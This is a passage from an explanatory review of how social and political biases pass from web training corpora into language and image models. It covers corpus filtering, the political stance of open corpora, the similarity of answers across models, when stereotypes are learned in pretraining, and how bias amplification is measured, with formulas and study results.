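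Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, all else equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Scores did not differ significantly between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. The filter therefore seems to measure how much a page sounds like professional prose, so it can exclude people's accounts of their own lives and keep well-written falsehoods.

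Newer filters have a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, so using formal writing as the standard doesn't always produce this result.

### Does size bring diversity?

Bender and colleagues concluded from these steps that "size doesn't guarantee diversity", because people whose views are already dominant are more likely to remain in the data at each stage. They also say that racist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population. Their evidence for this is mainly about who writes and whom filters exclude. A direct test would count such views in a corpus and compare the result with a survey.

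A critic could accept the whole account of selection and still prefer a larger corpus. If size does not guarantee diversity, it doesn't follow that a smaller corpus would be more diverse. Wikipedia, published books and newspapers, the usual contents of smaller collections, have narrow groups of authors too. Deas and colleagues' counts of African American English give this reply some support:

| Corpus | Documents | Flagged as African American English | Share |
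|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |

Dolma has more than a thousand times as many flagged documents as OpenWebText, but the flagged share is only about four times as high. The number of flagged documents can depend more on selection than on size. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a filter rates as educational, has about one seventieth as many flagged documents as RefinedWeb, even though it is nearly twice as large.

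Which column matters depends on the kind of bias. A model's error rate on a dialect probably depends heavily on the number of examples in that dialect, so a huge corpus could reduce a performance disparity even if the dialect remained a tiny share of the text. Viewpoint bias depends more on shares. If residents wrote 0.1% of the text about their neighbourhood, a model that reproduces the views in that text in proportion will express theirs in about one answer in a thousand, however many pages they have written.

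How positively a dataset describes a group can depend on its sources. Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. About 73% of these words were positive for "Jewish" and 66% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera.

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers choose what goes into a dataset, make a deliberate effort to include communities that write little online, and collect only as much as they can document. This would make omissions easier to find but would also give more influence to the people who choose the data.

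### The political balance of open corpora

Adding sources doesn't always change the balance of opinion. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled English documents from four corpora used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

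On average, about 5% of the documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In two datasets used for OLMo 3's post-training, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The classifier's labels probably understate the imbalance, because in tests it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. An imbalance isn't necessarily a fault, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal numbers.

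The researchers also measured each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, then

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The stance is 0.5 if 300 documents are in favour and 100 are against. On every issue, all the datasets leaned in the same direction, and the stances of the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96. The strength of the stances differed on some issues, including economic policy. But a developer who merged the four corpora would get a much larger dataset with almost the same political direction.

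### Comparing a model with survey respondents

To find out whose opinions a model expresses, researchers give it multiple-choice questions from surveys that people have already answered. They record the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask many times and count the answers, and then compare this distribution with that of each group of respondents. For questions whose options have a natural order, one measure is

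similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the minimum average number of steps that people in the group would have to move along the scale for their answers to match the model's. The score is then averaged over many questions.

Suppose a survey asks about banning cars from a city centre:

| | Support | Unsure | Oppose | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
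| Young city-dwellers | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Retired villagers | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.5 |

Half the villagers would have to move two steps to match the model, from opposing the ban to supporting it, so W is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A model that always chose "support" would score 0.7 with the young city-dwellers, because 40% of them don't support the ban. Low similarity can therefore mean either that a model's answers resemble another group's or that they vary too little.

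*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared the opinions language models express with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and people aged 65 or over. The models tested are now several generations old.

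Ceron and colleagues looked for the same kind of lean in newer models and compared it with the training data. They used 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Because a model's answer can change with the wording, they presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version.

The models mostly supported a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection, and mostly opposed restrictive migration policy. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. Eight issues are a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that the data caused the opinions. It also can't show whether a model exaggerates the stances in its data, since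 doubling all the model's stances would leave the correlation unchanged.

### How alike are different models' answers?

Surveys restrict a model to a few fixed options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used questions from real conversations with chatbots, each of which had many good answers. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 questions 50 times. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors.

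When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

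Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to comparing 0.8 with the similarity of random pairs of answers from the whole experiment, which was between 0.1 and 0.2 and makes 0.8 look very high. They argue that two answers to the same question will be similar anyway, because they share a topic, a language and often a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

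Part of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that the answers were concentrated. A river appeared in 80.5% of their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 of the original answers.

Neither paper shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and most people would probably complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human comparison, the experiments show that models repeat themselves and each other, but not that their answers are less varied than those of the people they learned from.

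### Three explanations for narrow answers

A view may be absent from a model's answers because it was missing from the training data, in which case changing the settings or the prompt should seldom recover it. The view may instead be in the data but rarely appear because the software favours more probable words. Drawing words in proportion to their full probabilities should then bring it back at roughly its share in the data. Or post-training may have made the view less likely, in which case the base model should express it more often than the finished one.

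Missing data is unlikely to explain which broad political positions models express. Ceron and colleagues' sample of Dolma 3, which was used to pretrain OLMo 3, contained 10,260 right-leaning documents and 18,196 left-leaning ones. Missing data is a more plausible explanation when communities write little online or filters remove their pages.

Low temperature doesn't explain the political results either, because Ceron and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also used a temperature of 1, but they set top-p to 0.9, which limits each step to the smallest set of most probable tokens that together account for at least 90% of the probability. If a model would otherwise begin with "river" 92% of the time and "thief" 8% of the time, it would always begin with "river" under this setting. The setting could therefore have hidden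 some of the models' variety. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with a cut-off that adjusts to the model's confidence. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but most pairs of answers stayed very similar.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training can isolate the effect of that stage. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished model on the eight policy issues, so its lean probably began in pretraining. Its post-training data were more one-sided, and stances differed in strength between stages. But base models follow instructions poorly, so their weaker stances may partly reflect confused answers. OLMo 3 is also the only model in the study for which data from every stage were available.

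The cause of similar open-ended answers across models is harder to trace. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text that other models wrote. Model-written text would make a corpus's sources less independent, even if it came from thousands of websites. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but another of their experiments shows how post-training could contribute. They had 25 people rate each answer in a set, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models, which developers use in post-training to grade a model's answers. The reward models agreed less with people when several answers were about equally good or when the raters disagreed with each other. Training on such scores could push a model towards one answer even when people like several equally well.

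### Can prompting recover minority views?

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics and tried five ways of rewording the request. In one, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and in another, to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%.

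The evidence that the models produced more ideas is weaker. The researchers calculated an effective number of ideas, which is four if four ideas are equally common and lower if one of them dominates. This number rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers that did not fit any single idea also roughly doubled, which makes the comparison less certain.

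Asking for several answers at once may work better. Some models responded to the plain request for a metaphor about time with a list. Of the 37 comparisons in the 750 answers, 26 appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Some models could evidently produce a wider range of comparisons than the single-metaphor answers showed. However, most of the lists came from five models, so the result may reflect differences between models as well as the format.

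The opinions of social groups may be harder to recover than unusual metaphors. When Santurkar and colleagues steered models towards particular groups, the models' answers still differed from those groups' survey answers. Ceron and colleagues also cite work in which researchers could change models' political leanings only slightly. In addition, users can prompt for a group's view only if they already know that the view exists. A city planner who asks a chatbot whether to ban cars may never think to ask what retired villagers would say.

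## How do biases pass from the data into a model?

Models pick up biases from web text mainly by learning which things tend to appear together. Learning these patterns helps a model predict text or match captions to pictures, but some of the patterns are stereotypes.

Take the corpus in which "the nurse said that" continues with "she" 70% of the time and with "he" the other 30%. The model's error on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so its average error here is

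error = −0.7 × log₂ p(she) − 0.3 × log₂ p(he)

Suppose a corpus uses "she" 70% of the time and the alternative 30%. A model that treats the two words as equally likely has an average error of 1 bit. One that matches the corpus's split has an error of 0.88 bits, and one that gives "she" a probability of 90% has an error of 1.10 bits. Training on prediction alone therefore pushes a model towards the skew of its corpus, although the next section describes conditions in which models overshoot it. Adding more text with the same split leaves the best prediction for "she" at 70%, but doubling the corpus with text that splits 50:50 would lower it to 60%.

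Learning to match images with captions works similarly. Suppose a batch of training data includes photographs of a woman and a man, both in plain blue clothes, captioned "a nurse at lunch" and "a mechanic at lunch". If nothing else in the pictures indicates their jobs, a CLIP-style model will match more such pairs correctly by placing images of women closer to "nurse" and images of men closer to "mechanic".

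### The same associations from two corpora

Word embeddings gave the first clear evidence of this route. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the 2017 journal version of the embedding study described earlier. GloVe learns only from counts of how often words occur near each other, so its link between European American names and pleasant words must come from those counts. The link can form even if a name never appears beside a pleasant word, as long as the two often appear near the same other words.

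In the 2016 preprint, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which researchers answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are would give a higher rating to a review that mentions an actor called Brad than to the same review with Jamal.

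The researchers repeated their tests on word2vec, a different embedding trained on Google News. The two embeddings' gender associations for job titles correlated at 0.88, so switching from general web pages to news articles, and from one algorithm to another, had little effect on which jobs were associated with men or women. One would expect this if both corpora describe the same labour market and share the same stereotypes.

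### Labelling 200 million people

The embedding study compared a model with psychological tests and labour statistics but did not measure the skew in the corpus. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured the skew in an image dataset. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl, and developers have used it to train several CLIP-style models.

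Detection software drew a box around every person it found. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to recognise at that size, which left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. They had three AI models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then trained and tested a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label the full dataset. They built a classifier for race and ethnicity in a similar way, with seven groups and an "unclear" category. All the labels record how people look to an observer, which may differ from how they describe themselves.

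The gender labels seem fairly reliable. The classifier matched existing human labels in 95% of cases on one dataset and 90% on another. Two people checked 648 images and found no case where it had confused a man with a woman. However, it sometimes assigned a gender where people chose "unclear", apparently based on clothes when most of the person was hidden. If it also relied on stereotypical surroundings, the measured skew would be too large.

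Race was harder to label. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 70% of pictures and would agree on 15% by chance, κ is 0.65. The average κ was 0.64 between the classifier and a person, and 0.65 between two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed, for example about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

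Men made up 42% of the boxes and women 35%. People labelled White made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, while more than half had no clear racial label. The captions also linked some groups with crime. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 words such as "thief", the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, and the share labelled Black was about one and a half times its usual level.

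### From the pictures to the models

To find out whether models inherit such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues compared the gender skew of thousands of words, including "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", in the dataset and in models. For each word, they found all the captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. The dataset's skew for that word was the share of these pictures that showed women.

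Researchers used a one-word version of the embedding association test to measure how much closer CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M place each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

The researchers also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, make pictures for each word until they had 100 usable ones or had made 500 in total. They then counted how often the person looked female. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expected to have similar proportions.

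The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict each model's skew from the dataset's skew. For one CLIP-style model, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs of women and men they used to test it. The figure was about 64% for both versions of Stable Diffusion. Counts of which words accompany pictures of women therefore predict most of the differences in how strongly these models associate words with gender. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

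These percentages are values of R², the square of the correlation. Like the correlations for political stances in the previous section, they can't show whether a model exaggerates the skews in its data. They also don't mean that the data caused 60 to 70% of the bias and something in the model caused the rest.

### What could the remainder be?

Some of the bias probably comes from indirect co-occurrence. Even if few images captioned with the word "midwife" show a person, the model may still link midwives with women because "midwife" appears near "maternity" and "maternity" appears with women. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct links. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention earlier pilot work in which embeddings predicted human associations much better than raw co-occurrence counts did, which also suggests that indirect links matter.

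When the researchers replaced the straight line with more flexible curves, R² rose by only one to three percentage points, so a curved relationship explains little of the remaining variation. They also mention the training software, the order in which it samples the data, and amplification by the model as possible causes, but testing these would require training new models.

Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error. Changing only the test photographs moved R² from 57% to 71%. Words also needed only 100 appearances in the captions to be included. If women appear in 30% of 100 pictures, that share has a standard error of nearly five percentage points from chance.

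The labelling method could also make the match look closer than it is. One of the three AI models that helped train the dataset's gender classifier also labelled the pictures from Stable Diffusion. If that model tends to label a blurry figure in a kitchen as a woman, it could have introduced the same error into both sets of labels.

### When does a language model learn stereotypes?

Testing a finished model can show what it learned but not when, so Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. This table shows checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The last column measures general language skill as the typical probability the model assigned to the correct final word of a story passage.

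| Training step | Share of pretraining completed | CrowS-Pairs score | Probability of the correct final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 7% |
| 40,000 | 2% | 58.4% | 13% |
| 130,000 | 7% | 58.1% | 15% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% | 21% |

Yahia and colleagues report that bias rose mainly in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. On CrowS-Pairs, 90% of the total increase had happened by step 40,000, after about 84 billion tokens. Continuing to 4 trillion tokens, almost 50 times as many, raised the score by only 1.3 percentage points, within the test's margin of error of about 2.4 points. Language skill kept improving throughout. The stereotypes in this test therefore seem to be among the easier patterns to learn, and more text from the same mixture neither removed them nor made them much stronger.

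To compare the model's scores with the corpus, the researchers calculated the difference in PMI for each test item, as in the earlier example of "Italy" with "lazy" and "diligent". They then checked whether the scores favored the stereotyped wording more strongly on items where the corpus associations did too. Word frequency and sentence length could create a false match, so the researchers ranked the items on every measure, used regression to remove the effects of those two factors, and correlated what was left.

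The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and consistently significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, which were trained on different corpora, and on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The finished base models also showed it for most kinds of bias when each was analysed separately. The correlation therefore appears to be general, but a significant correlation can still be weak. The researchers also did not edit the corpus to test whether the models' preferences would change.

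The paper also reports that bias scores and language skill correlated at 0.84 to 0.90 across all the pretraining checkpoints. This is weaker evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

### Does later training remove them?

Post-training barely changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was 59.8% before and 59.7% after. Scores in individual categories changed more, falling from 60% to 56% for race and rising from 53% to 58% for nationality.

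Yahia and colleagues also used StereoSet to measure how strongly three model families preferred stereotyped words about gender, race and professions. Only three of the nine changes after post-training were clearly larger than chance. OLMo 2's preference grew by 8% for gender and 14% for professions, and Qwen2.5's grew by 10% for professions.

The researchers then looked inside the models. In a sentence about Italy, for example, they added random noise to the vector for "Italy", which weakened the preference for "lazy" over "diligent". They restored one internal vector at a time from an undisturbed run and measured how much of the lost preference came back:

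recovery = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

Recovery is 1 if the preference returns completely and 0 if nothing changes. The researchers also inserted the base model's vector into the post-trained model, and vice versa. At the group's name in the first layer, recovery differed by at most 0.024 from what each model achieved with its own vector. Post-training evidently left these associations in almost the same form.

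The noise also exposed a weakness in the test. In OLMo 2, it reduced the preference for stereotyped wording about gender by only 40%, from 0.241 to 0.145. Some information about the group may have survived the noise, but part of the preference may also be unrelated to the group, perhaps because the stereotyped words are more common.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One is the framing effect, where a treatment sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate". To test for another, anchoring, they asked a model how much to allocate for some purpose, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The model had a positive score for anchoring if its answer moved closer to 74%. They tested 32 biases, a few of which, such as stereotyping, concern social groups.

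One experiment trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. It repeated each combination with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's random choices. If the instructions caused the biases, models trained on the same set should have had similar biases, whereas if pretraining caused them, the similarity should have been between models that shared a pretrained base.

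The pretrained base mattered more than the instructions. If each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models with the same instructions were 1.24 apart, and models with different instructions were 1.28 apart. The groups still overlapped considerably. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

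Before instruction training, neither base model showed much bias on a test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After training on their original instructions, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive, even when trained on the other model's instructions. Pretraining can therefore leave a tendency that appears only after instruction training, so a low score for a base model doesn't prove that its corpus was harmless.

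The experiment compares pretraining as a whole with later training, so it can't isolate the effect of the text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, design and training method. But if cognitive biases come from the text, broader data may not help much, since most people are prone to framing and anchoring whatever their background.

### Twenty-five recipes for a corpus

A better test of the text's role is to change the corpus and keep everything else the same. Yahia and colleagues did this with 25 models from the DataDecide suite. Each had about a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, but the data recipes differed. Some recipes left out one source, such as Reddit or computer code, from Dolma 1.7, a mixed corpus. Others filtered web pages more strictly, and three mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages.

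The models showed similar patterns across categories. On average, they preferred the stereotype in 75% of CrowS-Pairs items about disability and 67% of those about social class, but only 44% about religion and 43% about sexual orientation. Part of this pattern comes from the test sentences, since the untrained OLMo 2 scored even lower on religion and sexual orientation. A trained model may therefore have learned stereotypes about these groups even if it scores below 50%.

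The mixtures come closest to testing whether combining sources helps. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Dolma only) | 56.2% (53.8–58.5) | 61.0% (58.9–63.1) |
| 25% | 57.7% (55.3–60.0) | 61.8% (59.8–63.9) |
| 50% | 58.6% (56.2–60.9) | 61.4% (59.3–63.5) |
| 75% | 58.6% (56.2–61.0) | 63.5% (61.4–65.5) |
| 100% | 59.2% (56.8–61.5) | 61.9% (59.9–64.0) |

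On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either corpus alone, and Yahia and colleagues point out that the scores don't rise or fall steadily as the mixture changes. Taken at face value, this would mean that combining two corpora can make a model more stereotyped than either would alone. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the scores rise steadily as the mixture shifts from one corpus to the other, which is what one would expect from simple blending.

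The StereoSet peak may well be due to chance. All five intervals overlap, and the researchers tested only one training run per recipe. Among the ten smaller models mentioned earlier, which differed only in their random seeds, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. If the DataDecide models vary as much, the difference between two runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The peak is only 1.6 points above the score for DCLM-Baseline alone.

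Random variation between seeds may also account for about half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) among all 25 recipes. The recipes' standard deviation was 1.8 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.1 on StereoSet, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 for the ten seeds.

The recipes also differ less in breadth than one might expect from how many there are. Most select from similar English web text, and none tests the effect of adding many languages or text from societies that are scarce on the web. Mixing Dolma with DCLM-Baseline is somewhat like merging the four corpora in the previous section that all leaned the same way politically. Removing a source from Dolma changed the overall score by less than one point on either test. Removing Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions.

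The clearest reduction in bias came from narrowing the corpus, at least on one test. When developers kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The StereoSet score fell by only two points, to 60.0%, and those intervals overlap. But keeping the top 10% of another web corpus, as rated by a different classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.1% to 59.8%.

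The kind of text a filter selects seems to matter more than how much it removes. A filter that lowers a model's stereotype score can also disadvantage the groups concerned. FineWeb-Edu contains almost no African American English, so a model trained on similar text might produce fewer stereotypes but handle some speakers' English less well.

### Different biases from the same data

Co-occurrence is not the whole explanation, because models trained on the same data can have different biases. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores of Yahia and colleagues' ten seed models ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Someone who tested only the lowest-scoring model might conclude that the corpus had taught it no stereotypes on balance. Choosing the seed that scores best on one benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, since the model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

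The training task can matter too. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, applied an image version of the embedding association test to models trained on images without captions. Two of these, BEiT and ViT-MAE, have a similar design, and the researchers list both as trained on ImageNet-21k. Both learned by filling in hidden parts of images, but with different versions of the task. BEiT associated pleasant images more with photographs of European Americans than with photographs of African Americans (effect size 1.28), while ViT-MAE had the opposite association (effect size −0.81).

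The test behind this contrast may be unstable. The same paper includes three sizes of another model, iGPT, all trained on the same dataset and task. Their effect sizes on this test were 0.54, −0.47 and −0.77, so the effect reversed direction even though the data and task stayed the same. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some apparent biases about skin tone and weight, especially in the models' early layers, were connected with simple features such as pixel brightness.

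Other associations were more consistent. All six models in the main comparison linked women with family more than with careers, and all six placed pictures of Arab Muslims further from pleasant images than they placed pictures of other people. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute these shared biases to the data. Models may therefore differ most where the data contain only a weak pattern, because the training task or chance can then have more influence on the direction of the bias.

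The largest models had weaker associations on average than the smallest. Across the 15 tests, the mean effect size, ignoring direction, fell from 0.78 in the smallest iGPT to 0.53 in the largest. For ViT-MAE, it rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and then fell to 0.63 as the models got bigger, with most of the drop coming from a single test about body weight. A later section compares 131 CLIP-style models, which cover many more designs and datasets.

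Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the data directly, using an image generator to make 159,393 edited pictures in which, for example, a woman replaced a man. They trained two models from scratch with and without these pictures. The effect size for linking women with family fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in ViT-MoCo, which learns to match different views of the same picture, but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in ViT-MAE. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the added pictures clearly didn't help both models equally.

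## When does a model exaggerate the biases in its data?

Researchers have measured model outputs that are more skewed than the training data, even though minimising error should make a model match the skew in its data. Some of the excess comes from how researchers made the comparison. Whether more data would help depends on the cause.

### Counting who cooks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied two systems that label photographs. One learned from a dataset called imSitu to name the activity in a picture and who was doing it. The other learned from a dataset called COCO to list the objects in a picture and give the person's gender. The researchers defined a bias score for each activity or object o and gender g:

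b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [ c(o, woman) + c(o, man) ]

Here c is the number of pictures with that combination. For the gender with more than half of the training pictures for o, amplification is its score in the system's labels for new pictures minus its score in the training data.

In imSitu, 67% of the people cooking were women, but the trained system labelled 84% of cooks as women, an amplification of 0.17. The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 across 66 objects in COCO. Only 46% of the activities became more skewed, but those in which one gender's share started above 70% had an average amplification of 0.072.

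Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the systems' predicted labels to keep each gender ratio close to its value in the training data. This removed 40.5% of the amplification in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO with almost no loss of accuracy, so that much of the exaggeration was unnecessary for the task.

### From group to task and from task to group

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, objected that this measure combines two different errors. They imagined a set of 80 pictures, in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. Suppose a system's labels for these pictures add up as follows:

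| | Woman, painting | Woman, not painting | Man, painting | Man, not painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| System's labels | 36 | 4 | 4 | 36 |

The share of painters labelled as women rises from 75% to 90%, so the measure from 2017 gives an amplification of 0.15. But two different systems could have produced these labels. One might recognise everyone's gender correctly and use it to help guess who is painting, so that it wrongly labels six women as painting and misses six men who are. The other might recognise painting correctly and use it to help guess gender, so that it labels six male painters as women and six women who aren't painting as men.

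Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately:

group to task = P(labelled as painting | woman) − P(painting | woman)

task to group = P(labelled as a woman | painting) − P(woman | painting)

The system that uses gender as a clue scores 36/40 − 30/40 = 0.15 from group to task and zero from task to group. For the system that uses painting as a clue, the two scores are swapped. The full measure averages over all groups and tasks, and reverses the sign where a group and a task occur together less often than they would by chance. Men paint less than average here, so predicting an even lower rate for them also counts as amplification. *DPA* (2024) proposes a later measure that keeps the same two directions.

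Amplification from task to group and amplification from group to task need different remedies. Few applications need to label gender, and a developer can remove all amplification from task to group by not having the system do so. The system could still wrongly label a woman as painting because she is a woman.

Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the COCO system's labels. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% in the system's labels. The system reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but it also labelled too many people beside keyboards as men, so the exaggeration came from errors in recognising gender.

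The original measure could also get the direction of a bias wrong. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure classed ovens as linked with men. But men were 71% of all people in the dataset, so ovens were actually linked with women. When the system lowered men's share of the people with ovens by another ten points, the measure recorded less bias instead of more.

The system also labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky corrected this share by changing the cut-off for the label "man". Average amplification on the original measure then fell from 0.040 to 0.001, lower than the 0.021 from Zhao and colleagues' adjustment. Most of the average amplification in COCO therefore came from labelling too many people as men overall.

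Any measure of amplification also needs a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in missing pronouns and occupations. When it predicted pronouns from occupations, its amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested ten models and found amplification in 15 to 44% of the effects it measured, relative to survey data about real people. Such a result can show that a model exaggerates real differences, but the training text may already have exaggerated them.

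### Picking the likeliest label

The simplest cause of amplification is that a labelling system has to choose one answer. In the imSitu image dataset, 67% of the cooks are women. When a photograph doesn't show whether the cook is a man or a woman, a system trained on this data is more accurate if it exaggerates the skew. It is right 67% of the time if it always answers "woman", but only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²) if it preserves the ratio by answering "woman" for a random 67% of such pictures.

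If a system recognised the cook's gender in about half the pictures and answered "woman" for the rest, it would label about 84% of cooks as women, the figure Zhao and colleagues reported. Its internal probabilities could still match the data exactly, because the exaggeration happens when it turns them into labels. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature exaggerates a skew for the same reason.

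More training data can reduce this kind of amplification if it helps the system recognise more of the doubtful cases, but it can't help with pictures that don't show the person's gender.

### When the group is easier to recognise than the task

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a task in which they could control the skew in the data. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and randomly assigned half the kinds to a positive class and half to a negative one. An image network had to predict each photograph's class. The researchers created two groups by inverting the colors of some photographs. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive photographs and 80% of the negative ones.

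Like gender in photographs of cooks, inversion is a useful clue to the right answer and very easy to recognise, but it doesn't determine the answer. Hall and colleagues measured amplification from group to task, which is how much more the network's answers depended on inversion than the labels in the data did.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The network quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, such as inverted pictures in the negative class, but got most of the exceptions wrong. As it learned to recognise the objects, it relied less on inversion, and amplification fell, though it rose slightly again near the end.

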